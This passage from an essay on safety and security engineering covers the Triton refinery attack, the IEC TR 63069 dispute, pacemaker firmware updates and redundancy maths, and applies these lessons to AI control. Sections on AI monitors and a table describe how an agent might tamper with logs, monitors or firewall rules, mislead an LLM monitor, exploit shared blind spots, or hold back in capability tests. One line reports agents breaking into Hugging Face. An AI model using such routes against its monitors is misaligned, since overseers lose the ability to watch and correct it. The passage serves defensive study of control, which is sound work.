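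The invented figures from earlier show how much this matters. Let *f* be the yearly rate of dangerous pressure rises, *p* the chance that the controller fails to respond, and *a* the yearly rate at which attackers defeat both systems and cause an accident. The total rate is roughly

f × p + a

With *f* = 0.1, *p* = 0.001 and no attackers, the expected rate is one accident in 10,000 years. If *a* is 0.001, the total rises to 0.0011 accidents a year, or about one in 900 years. A controller that is ten times more reliable improves this only to about one in 990 years, because *a* stays the same. Spending the money on the firewall, or on getting people to turn the keys, would reduce the accident rate more.

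Nobody has a good value for *a*. Engineers estimate *p* from records of how similar parts have failed, but vendors often keep security flaws secret until they have a remedy, and a newly discovered flaw can suddenly change the risk. Like the pipeline's safety case, the argument therefore depends on a security claim, in this case that attackers can't reach or change the controller. The evidence for this claim can go out of date even if the equipment doesn't change. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, a safety standard for the process industries, requires a security assessment, but StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that it doesn't define the method or specify when to repeat the assessment.

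Safety controllers are still worth having after Triton. They don't run the process, so tampering with one does no physical harm while everything else works properly. An explosion would need a second failure, which is the reason for having two layers. But investigators concluded that the attackers had also got into the control system, so they could have caused the second failure themselves. An intruder with access to both layers is a common-cause failure, so the multiplication that gave one accident in 10,000 years is no longer valid.

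The attack invalidated the plant's safety argument some time before anyone knew. The argument was still invalid when the managers restarted the plant in August, because the investigators could not vouch for the controllers.

### The same problem with an AI monitor

The lesson for AI is an inference, since the Triton investigators were not discussing AI. An AI company may use a monitor, often another model, to watch what an agent does and block or report dangerous actions. The monitor's role in the safety argument resembles the safety controller's, because the argument relies on the monitor to catch the agent if it misbehaves. This argument fails if the agent can change the monitor's instructions, edit the logs it reads or switch it off, so a safeguard against a model must be secured, including from that model.

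An agent may be better placed to attack its monitor than the Triton group was to attack the refinery. The attackers had to break in and learn how an unfamiliar plant worked. A coding agent already has working credentials, and its ordinary tasks might include maintaining the monitor's software. If so, the company may still have only one layer of protection, even if it gives the agent and the monitor separate names and budgets. The agent can also try to mislead a monitor that is itself a language model, because the agent writes some of the text the monitor must judge.

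One defence, modelled on the key switch, is to require a person to approve each change to the monitor through a system the agent cannot use, and to withdraw that permission afterwards. Developers who have to update the monitor will find this annoying and will be tempted to leave the permission open, as the refinery's engineers did. The company could also have agents stop whenever the monitor fails or stops reporting, and save the records before restarting anything. Stopping an agent usually costs much less than stopping a refinery, so AI companies have less excuse for treating an unexplained monitor failure as a routine fault.

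## The IEC guide that let safety engineers assume security

The refinery's safety argument depended on attackers being unable to change the safety controllers, and safety engineers often cannot check such a claim. In a May 2019 guide for this situation, IEC TR 63069, the IEC advised that security specialists should protect the system and safety engineers should then assume in their analysis that the protection works. Several safety specialists thought this was bad advice, and the IEC has since drafted a more collaborative procedure.

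### The two families of standards

The IEC wrote the guide for people who have to use two families of standards together. One of these, IEC 61508, covers functional safety, which the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* defines as the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems working correctly. A refinery's safety controller is such a system, but a concrete wall around a storage tank isn't. The standard covers a system from the first hazard analysis to scrapping. It gives each safety function a "safety integrity level", a numerical target that limits how often the function may fail. Under the draft third edition, which appears on iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the target for a single system that acts only when needed can't be set below one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands.

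IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. InstMC's *Cyber Security in Industry* includes safety systems in that scope, along with both physical and digital damage. Engineers who use the standard divide a plant into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the connections between zones).

Each family uses terms fairly consistently, but the same word can mean different things in the two families. The guide has a table of twelve terms that are supposed to have multiple definitions. Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist in Bielefeld who became the guide's most persistent critic, pointed out that six of them have only one. His own research project had found 68 terms with several definitions.

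The guide itself, IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), explains that the committee was worried about security incidents affecting safety functions as plants became more connected. The committee asked whether engineers should manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate". The guide is a technical report, so it contains recommendations but no requirements.

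### How the guide divides the work

The "safety domain" is the safety activities that assigned people or organisations carry out under IEC 61508, and the results of those activities. The "security domain" is the equivalent for security activities under IEC 62443. Because both terms refer to work, two teams in the same control room can belong to different domains.

The guide defines the "security environment" as the "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". A countermeasure can be a device, such as a firewall, or a procedure, such as checking visitors' passes. A later clause describes the environment as the whole collection of countermeasures that protect the safety functions, including those at the perimeter, between the units inside it and on each unit. Ladkin complained that the committee had confused a collection with a place, since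 a collection has no perimeter.

Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, reduced the procedure to four steps, some of which the guide only implies:

1. Security specialists assess the threats and choose countermeasures.
2. Those countermeasures together form the security environment.
3. Safety engineers analyse the hazards, assuming that the environment is secure.
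4. They develop the rest of the system from the results of that analysis.

The assumption in step 3 comes from the guide's first guiding principle, which recommends that evaluations of safety functions assume effective security countermeasures.

### The case for assuming security

David Mentré defended the assumption with the example of railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending two trains onto the same track. If an attacker can replace its software, the interlocking might do anything, including cause a collision. In *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* (2019), Mentré doubted that designing the device to tolerate failures would remove the need for the assumption. He argued that a device that can detect an attack already has an effective security measure.

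Bruce Hunter, a member of the working group that wrote the guide, gave a more technical reason. As at the refinery, nobody has a good estimate of how often attacks will succeed, because engineers don't know all of a system's vulnerabilities or how skilled its attackers will be. Hunter (2019) added that an engineer who can't establish the probability of a failure should normally assume it will happen.

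The refinery example shows how much difference this makes. An engineer who follows the guide leaves out *a*, the yearly rate of accidents caused by attackers, and gets the earlier figure of one accident in 10,000 years. An engineer who assumes that attackers have already disabled the controller has to set *p*, the chance that it fails to respond, to 1. With dangerous pressure rises at 0.1 a year, that gives

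0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per year

or one accident every ten years. Neither figure is a good estimate for a plant with decent security. But the pessimistic assumption makes every controller look equally useless, whereas the guide's assumption at least lets an engineer compare one controller with another.

Separation also makes it clearer who does what. Security specialists know what they have to deliver, and safety engineers don't have to become experts in defending networks. Few people could do both jobs. *Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams* (Tahara, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with staff at five large Japanese suppliers of industrial products. One interviewee said that everyone was an expert in either safety or security, and nobody was split 60:40 between them. Another company preferred to keep the teams separate and let them consult each other rather than force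 them to integrate.

Hunter said the working group meant to reinforce the rule that a system isn't safe unless it is secure. On his reading, the safety analysis relies on the countermeasures only after security and safety specialists are satisfied that they are good enough. He conceded that the committee could have phrased the principle better. Ladkin (2019) replied that some of Hunter's colleagues meant exactly what they wrote and wanted safety and security evaluations to be entirely separate. Hunter's reading is much easier to defend, but engineers who buy the guide won't find his explanation in it.

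### An assumption nobody has to check

Ladkin accepted that a safety engineer could assume security if somebody had tried to ensure it. He objected mainly that the guide includes no check on whether the security assessment is complete.

He had given an example in *"Protected" Environments* (2018), before the guide came out. A control computer sits in one building and a turbine in another, so that the computer survives if the turbine flies apart. Cables carry commands from the computer to the turbine through a repeater, which boosts the signal. An engineer who assumes the link is secure will add a checksum to catch accidental errors but see no need for encryption. An employee with access to the repeater can then intercept the commands and change them. The security team may have protected both buildings well but overlooked the repeater, and the safety team has been told it needn't think about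 attackers.

Martyn Thomas made a similar complaint in the *IEC TR 63069* thread (Thomas, 2019). He read the guide as defining an environment with no vulnerabilities that could affect safety. He agreed that everyone would like one, but said the definition didn't help anyone build it or prove that they had it, and that he could just as well define a "magic money tree". At a symposium in York the following February, Thomas (2020) called the guide "misleading" in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, and Ladkin (2020) called its notion of a security environment "overly-strong" in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*.

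Ladkin also asked whether anyone knew of a civilian safety system with such an impenetrable environment. If hardly any existed, he argued, a standards body shouldn't base its advice on one. That is a demanding test, because safety engineers also rely on assumptions about maintenance and power supplies that are never perfectly true. But security assumptions are different because an attacker will look for the place where they fail.

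In the same *IEC TR 63069* thread, Matthew Squair (2019) asked whether a whitelist that protects a safety function, by blocking everything except approved items, would need the same level of assurance as the function itself. Requiring equal assurance seems reasonable, since a failure of the whitelist could disable the function. But Hunter acknowledges that nobody can assure security with the same certainty as a safety function. A claim that a shutdown system fails only once in 10,000 demands therefore covers only the failures that engineers know how to measure.

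### Security measures that harm safety

Squair also asked whether the guide's writers had assumed that security measures never harm safety. Ladkin answered that they had ignored the point. His answer was too harsh, at least for the published version. Hunter explains the guide's third guiding principle, on compatibility, as dealing with this problem, and he gives convincing railway examples: security software might mistake a legitimate signal for an attack and block it, a test of the defences might accidentally operate live equipment, and an expired certificate might lock staff out during an emergency.

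The second principle deals with the opposite problem, in which a safety measure weakens security. For instance, staff may need an emergency password for the interlocking, which an attacker could also use.

Ladkin also asked where anyone would settle such conflicts. He imagined an airport whose vending machines must always be available, so the terminal has to stay open day and night. Its security engineer wants the terminal open only when a guard is on duty. Each requirement makes sense by itself, and the two engineers can work separately for months without noticing the contradiction. Ladkin wanted a standard to say where people must compare the requirements and resolve any contradictions, and he thought complete separation ruled this out.

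The published guide includes a short clause on trade-off analysis. According to Tahara and colleagues, it also recommends that safety and security experts share and review conflicts at every stage of a system's life, but gives too little detail on how to do this. The objection therefore holds in a weaker form, because the guide recommends coordination but leaves companies to work out the method.

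Many may not have done so. Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, reported that most of the safety and security assessments he saw were separate. In the same discussion as Hunter, Bishop (2019) said he had seen cases where the safety assessor wasn't allowed to read the security recommendations, although the two sets of recommendations sometimes conflict.

Some of the Japanese suppliers said safety and security rarely clashed. Tahara and colleagues attribute this partly to separate risk assessments, which kept conflicts from surfacing, and partly to security staff finding it hard to argue once somebody mentioned a safety risk. One company wanted to encrypt its control traffic but feared that even a momentary stop would cause damage. It aimed for a compromise based on hashing, which can reveal that a message has changed but doesn't keep it secret. The study had seven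 participants, too few to show how common any of this is, but it suggests that a lack of reported conflicts between safety and security is poor evidence that assessing them separately works.

### ETSI's list of threats

Ladkin preferred the approach of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which uses the term "security environment" for something more modest. In the current version of its method (ETSI, 2025), the security environment is a written description. The analyst lists the system's assets, the assumptions about how and where people will use it, the threats that need specific protection, how someone could carry them out, and any security policies that apply.

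For the turbine, such a list might include an outsider sending false commands over the internet but omit an employee at the repeater. A safety engineer who reads the list can notice the omission and ask about it. If the list isn't corrected, the engineer knows that the protection covers only the listed threats. Specialists can also check whether the countermeasures are sufficient against each listed threat. Ladkin suggested a formal logic for analysing authentication, though he admitted it isn't easy to use.

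ETSI partly provides the check that Ladkin found missing from the IEC guide. It lets analysts treat part of a system as surroundings and leave it out of their analysis only if they can show that someone has done a reasonable risk analysis of it. They must also repeat the assessment with the countermeasures in place, since a countermeasure can have weaknesses of its own.

A list can still leave out the threat that matters, as the designers of the reinforced cockpit door left out the pilot. As with the nuclear industry's design basis threat, nobody promises protection against anything beyond ETSI's list. But people can dispute a list and add to it, which is hard to do with a statement that all relevant countermeasures are effective.

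### A draft with joint steps

The IEC has been working on a replacement. PERA's *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, a set of training slides by the engineer Ian Gibson, describes a committee draft of a technical specification, IEC TS 63069, that combines the guide with a 2020 IEC document on life-cycle requirements.

In the draft procedure, safety engineers first identify the hazards and the safety functions that would prevent them. The worst consequences they find go into a first assessment of cyber risk. Engineers then divide the system into zones and conduits and write initial safety requirements. If the risk is still too high, a detailed security assessment follows. The team then consolidates the security requirements with the safety requirements, and if it can't reconcile them, it reconsiders the project's basic inputs.

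Safety engineers, security engineers, control engineers and people who know the process all take part before the company freezes its cost and time estimates. This is a fairly direct answer to Ladkin's question about where people compare requirements. The draft also brings the hazards into the security assessment, so the security team knows which equipment could kill someone.

The draft defines a conflict as a situation where a system can't achieve its required performance because safety measures and security countermeasures are not coordinated. Under this definition, two measures can work against each other without being in conflict. For example, if encryption delays a shutdown command by a hundredth of a second and the plant can tolerate half a second, there is no conflict.

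The definition fits the cockpit door less well. Aircraft designers, pilots and regulators discussed the door together, and better coordination would not have produced a lock that could distinguish a hijacker from a captain. The draft procedure covers this kind of problem better, because a team that can't reconcile the requirements has to reconsider what it asked the system to do. For an airliner, that could mean keeping a second person in the cockpit.

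Gibson's slides describe the draft as purely informative and subject to revision, so companies might be free to ignore it. The 2019 guide was meant to stay unchanged until its "stability date" of 2026 (IEC, 2019). It has reached that date, and the committee can now confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it.

### What the third edition of IEC 61508 requires

The dispute also affected the main safety standard, IEC 61508. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, describes two rival proposals for its third edition. His own would have changed "should" to "shall" in two places, so that engineers had to consider security vulnerabilities when analysing hazards. It would also have obliged them to write security requirements addressing those vulnerabilities and to make sure the system met them. The other proposal excluded security analysis from the standard altogether.

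The IEC took a middle position. Its 2025 draft requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, in all relevant phases of the system's life. It doesn't specify the precautions that might stop an intruder, and refers readers to IEC 62443 for security. For coordination between safety and security, it still refers them to the 2019 guide, which Ladkin and Thomas criticised.

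This edition was not yet in force in early December 2026. The vote on Part 1, on general requirements, closed on 13 November, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* still lists that part as in development. Part 2, on hardware, is at the same stage. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

At a plant like Petro Rabigh, the new requirement would make engineers consider what happens if someone tampers with the safety controllers, which would give them a good reason to demand a well-configured firewall. Keeping it well configured would still fall under IEC 62443 and depend on the people who apply it.

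### The same assumption in AI control

The IEC wrote its guide for industrial plants, so applying it to AI companies is an inference. An AI control team is in a similar position to the safety engineers. When it argues that a monitor will catch a misbehaving agent, it assumes that the logs are complete, that the network blocks unapproved connections and that access rights limit what the agent can touch. If a security team looks after all three, the control team may be tempted to assume they work without checking. The arguments for separation also apply here, because someone skilled at studying models' behaviour may know little about firewalls.

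But an AI agent does its normal work inside the protected area. Its position is much like that of the employee at the repeater, and the IEC would call the agent's misuse of valid credentials an "inside attack". If the agent's tasks include maintaining the logging code or the firewall rules, the claim that the countermeasures are "in place and effective" is partly a claim about the agent's own work.

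Taking security for granted would also make the control argument inconsistent. AI control supposes that the model may be working against its developers, so it in effect sets the probability of an attempted attack to 1. A control team that assumes a secure environment sets the probability of a successful attack on the logs to 0. The team would then be monitoring the agent's commands because the agent may be hostile, while assuming that the same agent could do no harm by editing the logging code.

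An ETSI-style list could expose this inconsistency, provided that the agent itself is on the list of threats. The two teams could go through each assumption together:

| Control assumption | How the agent might defeat it | Evidence the security team could provide |
|---|---|---|
| The logs are complete | It changes the code that writes them | The agent can't alter old records, and a person approves changes to the code |
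| The network blocks unapproved connections | It edits the rules or sends data through an approved service | The rules are out of its reach, and testers have tried the approved services |
| Access rights limit what it can touch | It finds another user's password or grants itself more access | Passwords expire quickly, and a system it can't change grants access |

ETSI already recommends giving people only the access they need and keeping connections open as briefly as possible. It also endorses "zero trust", in which trusting one connection is no reason to trust the next. These principles suit an agent inside the perimeter better than the IEC's protected area does, but they make the agent slower and less convenient to use.

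AI companies can also test their assumptions in a way that a refinery can't, by putting the agent in a copy of the environment and asking it to defeat the logging. If it succeeds, the assumption was wrong, but a failure is less informative because a misaligned model might hold back on purpose. The company would also have to repeat the test with every more capable model, which might get around defences that stopped the previous one.

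## Conflicts over updates, shutdowns and redundancy

A joint meeting of safety and security engineers, like the one the IEC's draft procedure proposes, works better if the participants know which conflicts to look for. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, by Menon and Vidalis, lists conflicts that can arise from a system's first requirements through to maintenance, and describes what each profession usually wants at each stage. Not every system will have all of these conflicts, but each is common enough to be worth checking for.

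Some conflicts are technical. For example, an attacker can sometimes work out an encryption key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it. Adding random delays makes this harder, but it also makes it harder for a safety engineer to show that a shutdown command will always arrive in time. But the conflicts that cause trouble in almost any industry are mostly about what people do once the system is running.

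### What people disagree about once a system is running

Security teams want to install a patch quickly, because attackers may already know about the hole it closes. But safety engineers have to validate the patched system again, because its safety argument was about the old code. More critical systems need more thorough validation, so the systems where a break-in would do the most harm can also take the longest to patch.

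Even small updates can cause conflict. Security staff expect to update an allow list, which names the programs or connections a system accepts, whenever they need to, but under safety rules each update is a software change and needs an impact assessment. Safety engineers also prefer to leave their software development computers unchanged during a project. An attacker who knows this can expect any vulnerability in those computers to remain unpatched until the project ends.

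After a break-in, security staff usually isolate the compromised machine to contain the attacker and preserve the evidence. But other equipment may depend on that machine. If it runs the cooling pumps of a chemical reactor, disconnecting it could let the reactor overheat. Safety engineers would first bring the whole plant into a safe state, which may mean leaving the attacker connected for a while.

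Switching everything off and restoring a backup can be dangerous for a similar reason. Engineers often design critical systems to degrade gracefully, losing their less important functions first, and a sudden shutdown skips those steps. Menon and Vidalis think organisations without well-prepared procedures are especially likely to shut everything down and restore a backup.

Safety and security teams may also disagree about whether to stop an incident at once. A safety engineer gains nothing by letting a leak continue, but a security team may let an attack continue for a time to learn what the attacker wants or to protect something more valuable elsewhere. At the Saudi refinery, investigators might have lost their copy of the malware if they had alerted the attackers earlier. But the plant was running again, so every hour spent watching also put workers at risk.

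Finally, safety engineers like to publish accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them, as the BEA did after the Germanwings crash. Publishing a security weakness, however, can help attackers exploit it in systems that nobody has fixed yet.

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters, which was betting that St. Jude Medical's share price would fall, published a report claiming that hackers could attack the company's heart implants. According to Baranchuk, Refaat and colleagues in *Cybersecurity for Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, Muddy Waters warned neither the manufacturer nor the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) beforehand. Other researchers tried to reproduce the attack and found no effect on the device's essential functions. Still, the report contributed to an FDA warning letter that urged the manufacturer to improve its security.

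One argument for keeping device vulnerabilities secret is that patients might panic. In *Beyond Clinical Risk*, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026) asked 2,666 people in the United States to imagine that they needed a pacemaker. Participants chose between a connected and an unconnected model, then learned that the connected one had a vulnerability. More detailed notices increased their confidence in the device's security, particularly when the notice came from the FDA. Few people changed their choice. Real patients may be more anxious than survey participants, but the result weakens the case for withholding this information from them. It doesn't address the concern that details help attackers.

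### The 2017 pacemaker update

In August 2017, Abbott, which had bought St. Jude Medical, released new firmware (the software built into a device) for its pacemakers. The FDA warned that an attacker could reprogram pacemakers running the old firmware, which about 465,000 people in the United States had (Vidya Menon, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, 2026). The new firmware accepted commands only from authorised equipment.

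Patients had to visit a clinic, where someone held a wand over the implant for about three minutes. Meanwhile the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. Abbott based its estimates of the risks on earlier firmware updates, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. Baranchuk and colleagues give Abbott's rates, which can be applied to all 465,000 patients:

| What goes wrong | Expected rate | Patients affected if everyone updates |
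|---|---|---|
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |
| It loses its settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| The update fails | 0.161% | about 749 |

Most of these roughly 870 patients would still have a working pacemaker. After an incomplete installation, the device reloads its old firmware. A doctor can restore lost settings from a copy, which the FDA advised making before the update. The 14 complete failures would be the most dangerous, especially for people whose hearts depend on the device. Abbott recommended updating these people's pacemakers only where temporary pacing equipment was available.

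If nobody updated, all 465,000 patients would remain exposed to the vulnerability, but being exposed is very different from being attacked. Nobody knew of any attack on these pacemakers. It is still possible to work out how likely an attack would have to be to justify the update. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker disables a given patient's pacemaker during its remaining life. If the update prevents all such attacks, it avoids more complete failures than it causes when

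465,000 × q > 14

so *q* has to be above about 0.00003, or one in 33,000.

Steven Zweibel, a heart specialist at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, put the chance of being hacked at one in a billion, according to Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*. His figure was a way of saying "very unlikely" and had no data behind it. If it were accurate, the expected number of victims among all 465,000 patients would be about 0.0005, and the update would clearly be a mistake. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA called the risk "unacceptable" and warned doctors against assuming that it was too low to matter, but the FDA could not force anyone to update.

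An attack could also do more harm than a failed update, because a pacemaker that fails during the update does so in a clinic, with help nearby, whereas an attack could happen anywhere. That makes the update worthwhile at a somewhat lower *q*. But a hacker would have had to get close to each victim, which makes attacks on thousands of patients hard to imagine.

Several hospitals, including Hartford and NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell, advised against the update. A doctor at the University of Kansas Health System judged a new pacing problem far more likely than a security breach. Baranchuk and colleagues reported that most people thought the opposite. Some doctors avoided raising the subject with patients, so those patients could not choose for themselves.

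By October 2017 the FDA had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during updates, none involving serious harm. Abbott wouldn't say how many patients had updated, so outsiders couldn't calculate a rate. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a later study in which a quarter of patients received the update at their next visit, with no pacing failures. This result is reassuring about common problems, but it takes about 100,000 updates without a complete failure to be 95% confident that the true rate of such failures is below 0.003%.

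Later experience gives some support to the doctors who declined. Vidya Menon counts 18 FDA notices about medical cybersecurity between 2013 and January 2025, and no reported injuries or deaths from the vulnerabilities. This record is weaker evidence than it appears, because an attack on a pacemaker might be mistaken for an ordinary fault.

### A shock from an unfinished update

The calculation for the pacemakers assumes that old firmware does no harm unless someone attacks. A case involving one of Abbott's implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous, shows that this assumption can be wrong. Medical Xpress' *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022) describes a woman who went to an emergency department after two shocks, neither preceded by symptoms.

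Abbott could update the bedside monitors that communicate with these defibrillators remotely, and had updated nearly all the active ones. The defibrillators themselves could be updated only at a clinic, and only 24% of eligible ones had been. The woman's defibrillator, which had not been updated, connected to and disconnected from her updated monitor several times in a short period, detected this as a possible cyberattack and switched to backup mode. In that mode the device delivers a shock whenever the heart beats faster than 146 times a minute. She had atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that had pushed her heart rate above 150 before, and her doctors concluded that this was the most likely cause of the shocks.

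The backup mode was a reasonable response to an attack on a typical patient, but it was unsafe for her. The monitors' update had also made the old firmware riskier, since most of these overloads occur when an updated monitor communicates with an outdated defibrillator. A doctor who put off the defibrillator's update to avoid a malfunction left the patient with a combination that could also malfunction. This was the first reported case, so the risk may be small, but almost three-quarters of the affected defibrillators had the same mismatch.

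### Why a second safeguard helps less against an attacker

Engineers often guard against faults with redundancy, which means having more than one component able to do the same job. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 dangerous event in 100. If their faults are independent, both miss the same event with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 events.

In practice, safeguards share power supplies, maintenance crews and design mistakes. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that engineers have analysed common-cause failures for almost fifty years without agreeing on a definition. A simple way to include them is to assume that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables both. With β at 5%, the probability that both miss an event is

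(0.05 × 0.01) + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

which is about six times the figure for independent faults. According to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, IEC 61508 gives a range for β of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for equipment in the field, such as sensors. At 10%, the result rises to about 0.0011. A third safeguard would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from them.

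Now suppose that someone attacks the safeguards during 2% of dangerous events, and that half of these attacks defeat both. This adds

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

which is about 17 times the contribution from faults. The total is now slightly worse than for a single safeguard that faces only faults. An analyst can't deal with this by choosing a more cautious β, since even a β of 100%, where the two safeguards always fail together, gives only 0.01.

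An attacker is much more dangerous to redundant safeguards than a shared fault is, because the attacker looks for whatever the safeguards have in common. A power failure disables two safeguards only if they happen to use the same supply, but an attacker who knows that both accept the same administrator's password will try to obtain it.

Diversity, meaning safeguards with different designs, makes this harder. If each design independently fails against half the attacks, both fail against only a quarter, and the attack adds 0.005 instead of 0.01. But Menon and Vidalis point out that different components usually come from different suppliers, each of which gives attackers another possible way in. A design that protects better against faults may therefore be easier to sabotage before it is installed. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, try to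 quantify this trade-off by modelling both the attacker's effort and the supply chain.

Some security specialists go further and argue that identical backups are useless against a systematic attack and that diversity has doubtful value. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) partly disagree in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, finding that some lessons from reliability still apply. The example suggests they are right. A second safeguard is useful against an attacker if defeating it takes separate work, but it adds very little if the same password opens both.

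### Faults and attacks in one diagram

An attack-fault tree combines the fault tree and the attack tree, with the harm that people want to prevent as its top event. For the two safeguards, it would look like this:

- Both safeguards miss a dangerous event: about 0.0106
  - A shared fault disables both: 0.0005
  - Separate faults disable both: 0.0095 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.0001
  - An attack disables both: 0.01
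    - Someone attacks: 0.02
    - The attack then succeeds: 0.5

Any one of the three main branches is enough to cause the top event. The attack needs both of its steps, in order. The attack accounts for about 94% of the total, so reducing it should come before buying more reliable hardware.

A combined tree is necessary when harm requires both a fault and an attack; otherwise, two separate trees could hold the same information. For example, an attacker might disable one of two safeguards while engineers have the other switched off for repair. A fault tree leaves out the attacker, and an attack tree may be drawn as if both safeguards were running, so analysts using separate trees could miss this combination.

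Analysts can also give each attack step a cost, a duration and the skills it requires. Kolb and colleagues describe how software then turns the tree into a model of events over time and estimates, for example, the chance that an attack succeeds within a given budget. This estimate helps a company that expects thieves with a few thousand dollars but doesn't think it can stop a government.

The survey also found several weaknesses in such trees. The basic trees assume that their lowest-level events are independent. If a safeguard is off for repair 1% of the time, an attack at a random moment has a 1% chance of happening while it is off. But an attacker who has read the maintenance schedule will wait until it is off. The analyst has to notice this dependence and build it into the model.

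Conflicts like the one over the locked door are also awkward to represent. Attack-fault trees have no standard symbol for "not", so the analyst has to enter "locked" and "unlocked" as separate events and set the probability of one to zero when the other occurs. The tree then treats being trapped in a fire and being burgled as two routes to the same top event, and it can't show which is worse.

Only five of the fourteen methods in the survey, including attack-fault trees, could express all four relations between safety and security: conflict, dependence, reinforcement and independence. Two others, Alloy and Event-B, check whether a system's rules are logically consistent but don't calculate probabilities. When Kolb and colleagues modelled the door in Event-B, the requirements were consistent only if a fire and a burglary never happened at the same time, which a designer might have assumed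 without noticing.

None of the methods included a measure for trading off safety against security, and nobody had tried any of them on a large system. The attack-fault trees in the published case studies had at most 24 gates (the junctions that combine events). A safety case for a whole refinery or data centre would need a much larger tree than anyone had tested.

### Whether an attack can have a probability

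The 2% chance of an attack was invented, and some people doubt that even a real estimate would be very meaningful. Engineers usually calculate risk as likelihood times consequence, treating the two as independent. Menon and Vidalis object that an attacker chooses targets partly for the consequences. A criminal may be more likely to attack a plant because an explosion there would be expensive, whereas that expense has no effect on whether a corroded valve fails. If doubling the possible damage also doubles the number of attempts, the risk goes up fourfold.

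Because motives matter so much, and a newly discovered flaw can suddenly change the risk, security assessments often avoid numbers altogether.

Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability in security. One way to justify this use is to treat a probability as a statement of what the assessor knows, as one framework surveyed by Kolb and colleagues does. A doctor can then call an attack on a pacemaker unlikely without a record of past attacks to count. This makes calculation possible, but well-informed people can still disagree as widely as the FDA and Hartford Hospital did.

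A more practical reply is to include the attacker's choices in the calculation. Suppose the attack on the two safeguards can use a stolen password, which works half the time, or a flaw in their shared update server, which works 40% of the time. If passwords became impossible to steal, the attacker would switch to the update server, and the attack would still add 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. An analyst who ignored the switch might think the whole 0.01 had been removed. An attack tree can show the remaining risk because its calculation uses the attacker's best remaining route.

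People can also look for the point at which their decision would change, as with the pacemakers. In the example with two safeguards, attacks contribute more than faults if someone attempts one in more than about 1 of every 850 dangerous events. Engineers who would never agree on an exact rate may still agree that it is higher than this, and decide to work on the passwords first. The objection does seem to hold against precise totals, because nobody has the precision needed to claim that both safeguards fail only once in 10,000 events, attacks included.

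### Which conflicts AI companies share

Menon and Vidalis wrote about safety-critical systems in general, so applying their list to AI companies is an inference. The conflict over patches carries over, and in one way it is harder. An engineer can read the changed code in an ordinary software patch, but nobody can read a retrained model to see what else has changed, so a company that retrains a model to fix a weakness has to repeat many of its tests. The company is still in a much better position than a cardiologist, because it can try the new model on a small share of tasks and go back to the old one if something goes wrong.

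The defibrillator case is also relevant to AI control. An AI company might update its agents every few weeks but leave the monitor that watches them unchanged. The old monitor could flag the new agents' ordinary behaviour as an attack or miss unfamiliar behaviour. Testing the agents and the monitor separately would not reveal these errors, so the company needs to test the combination it will run.

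Isolating an AI agent is usually easier than isolating a pump controller, but the conflict returns when other work depends on the agent. If the agent is halfway through moving a customer database, cutting it off could leave the data split between two systems. The company can avoid most such problems by dividing these jobs in advance into steps that are safe to stop between.

AI companies can stop an incident and still study how it might have continued, by pausing the agent, saving its state and running a copy in an isolated environment. Defenders can't do this with a human intruder. The copy may behave differently if it recognises the test, but having this option makes it hard to justify letting the live agent continue.

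AI companies may find it harder to share lessons than device makers do. If a company publishes exactly how an agent got past its monitor, other companies can check their own. But the description may also end up in the training data of later models, or in web pages that agents can search. A reasonable compromise is to publish the type and severity of the failure and share the working details privately.

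The arithmetic of redundancy applies to monitors. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 dangerous action in 100, but both use the same underlying model, so half of each one's misses come from shared blind spots. Both then miss about 1 action in 200. The second monitor halves the misses, whereas an independent one would cut them a hundredfold. An agent that looks for the shared blind spots would evade both monitors more often.

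Menon and Vidalis also list a disagreement about using AI. Existing safety standards don't recommend it for the most critical systems, while advanced security monitoring relies on it to find suspicious activity. A company with thousands of agents can hardly have people read everything the agents do, so it will probably need AI monitors whatever the standards recommend. It can still use simpler software for the last line of defence, such as a fixed limit on what an agent can delete.

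The conflict over random delays matters little for an agent that writes code, since nobody is hurt if a reply arrives a few milliseconds late, but it could matter for one that controls a robot. AI companies also face a conflict that isn't on the list. A model's safeguards against misuse can hinder people responding to an attack, as they did after OpenAI's evaluation agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

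## A misaligned AI model as an insider threat

When an AI agent does something it shouldn't, the company has to decide what kind of event it is. If the agent is faulty, engineers should find and correct the flaw. If the agent acted against the company, someone should also cut off its access, save the records and check what else it has done. Definitions of safety and security differ on which description fits a misaligned model.

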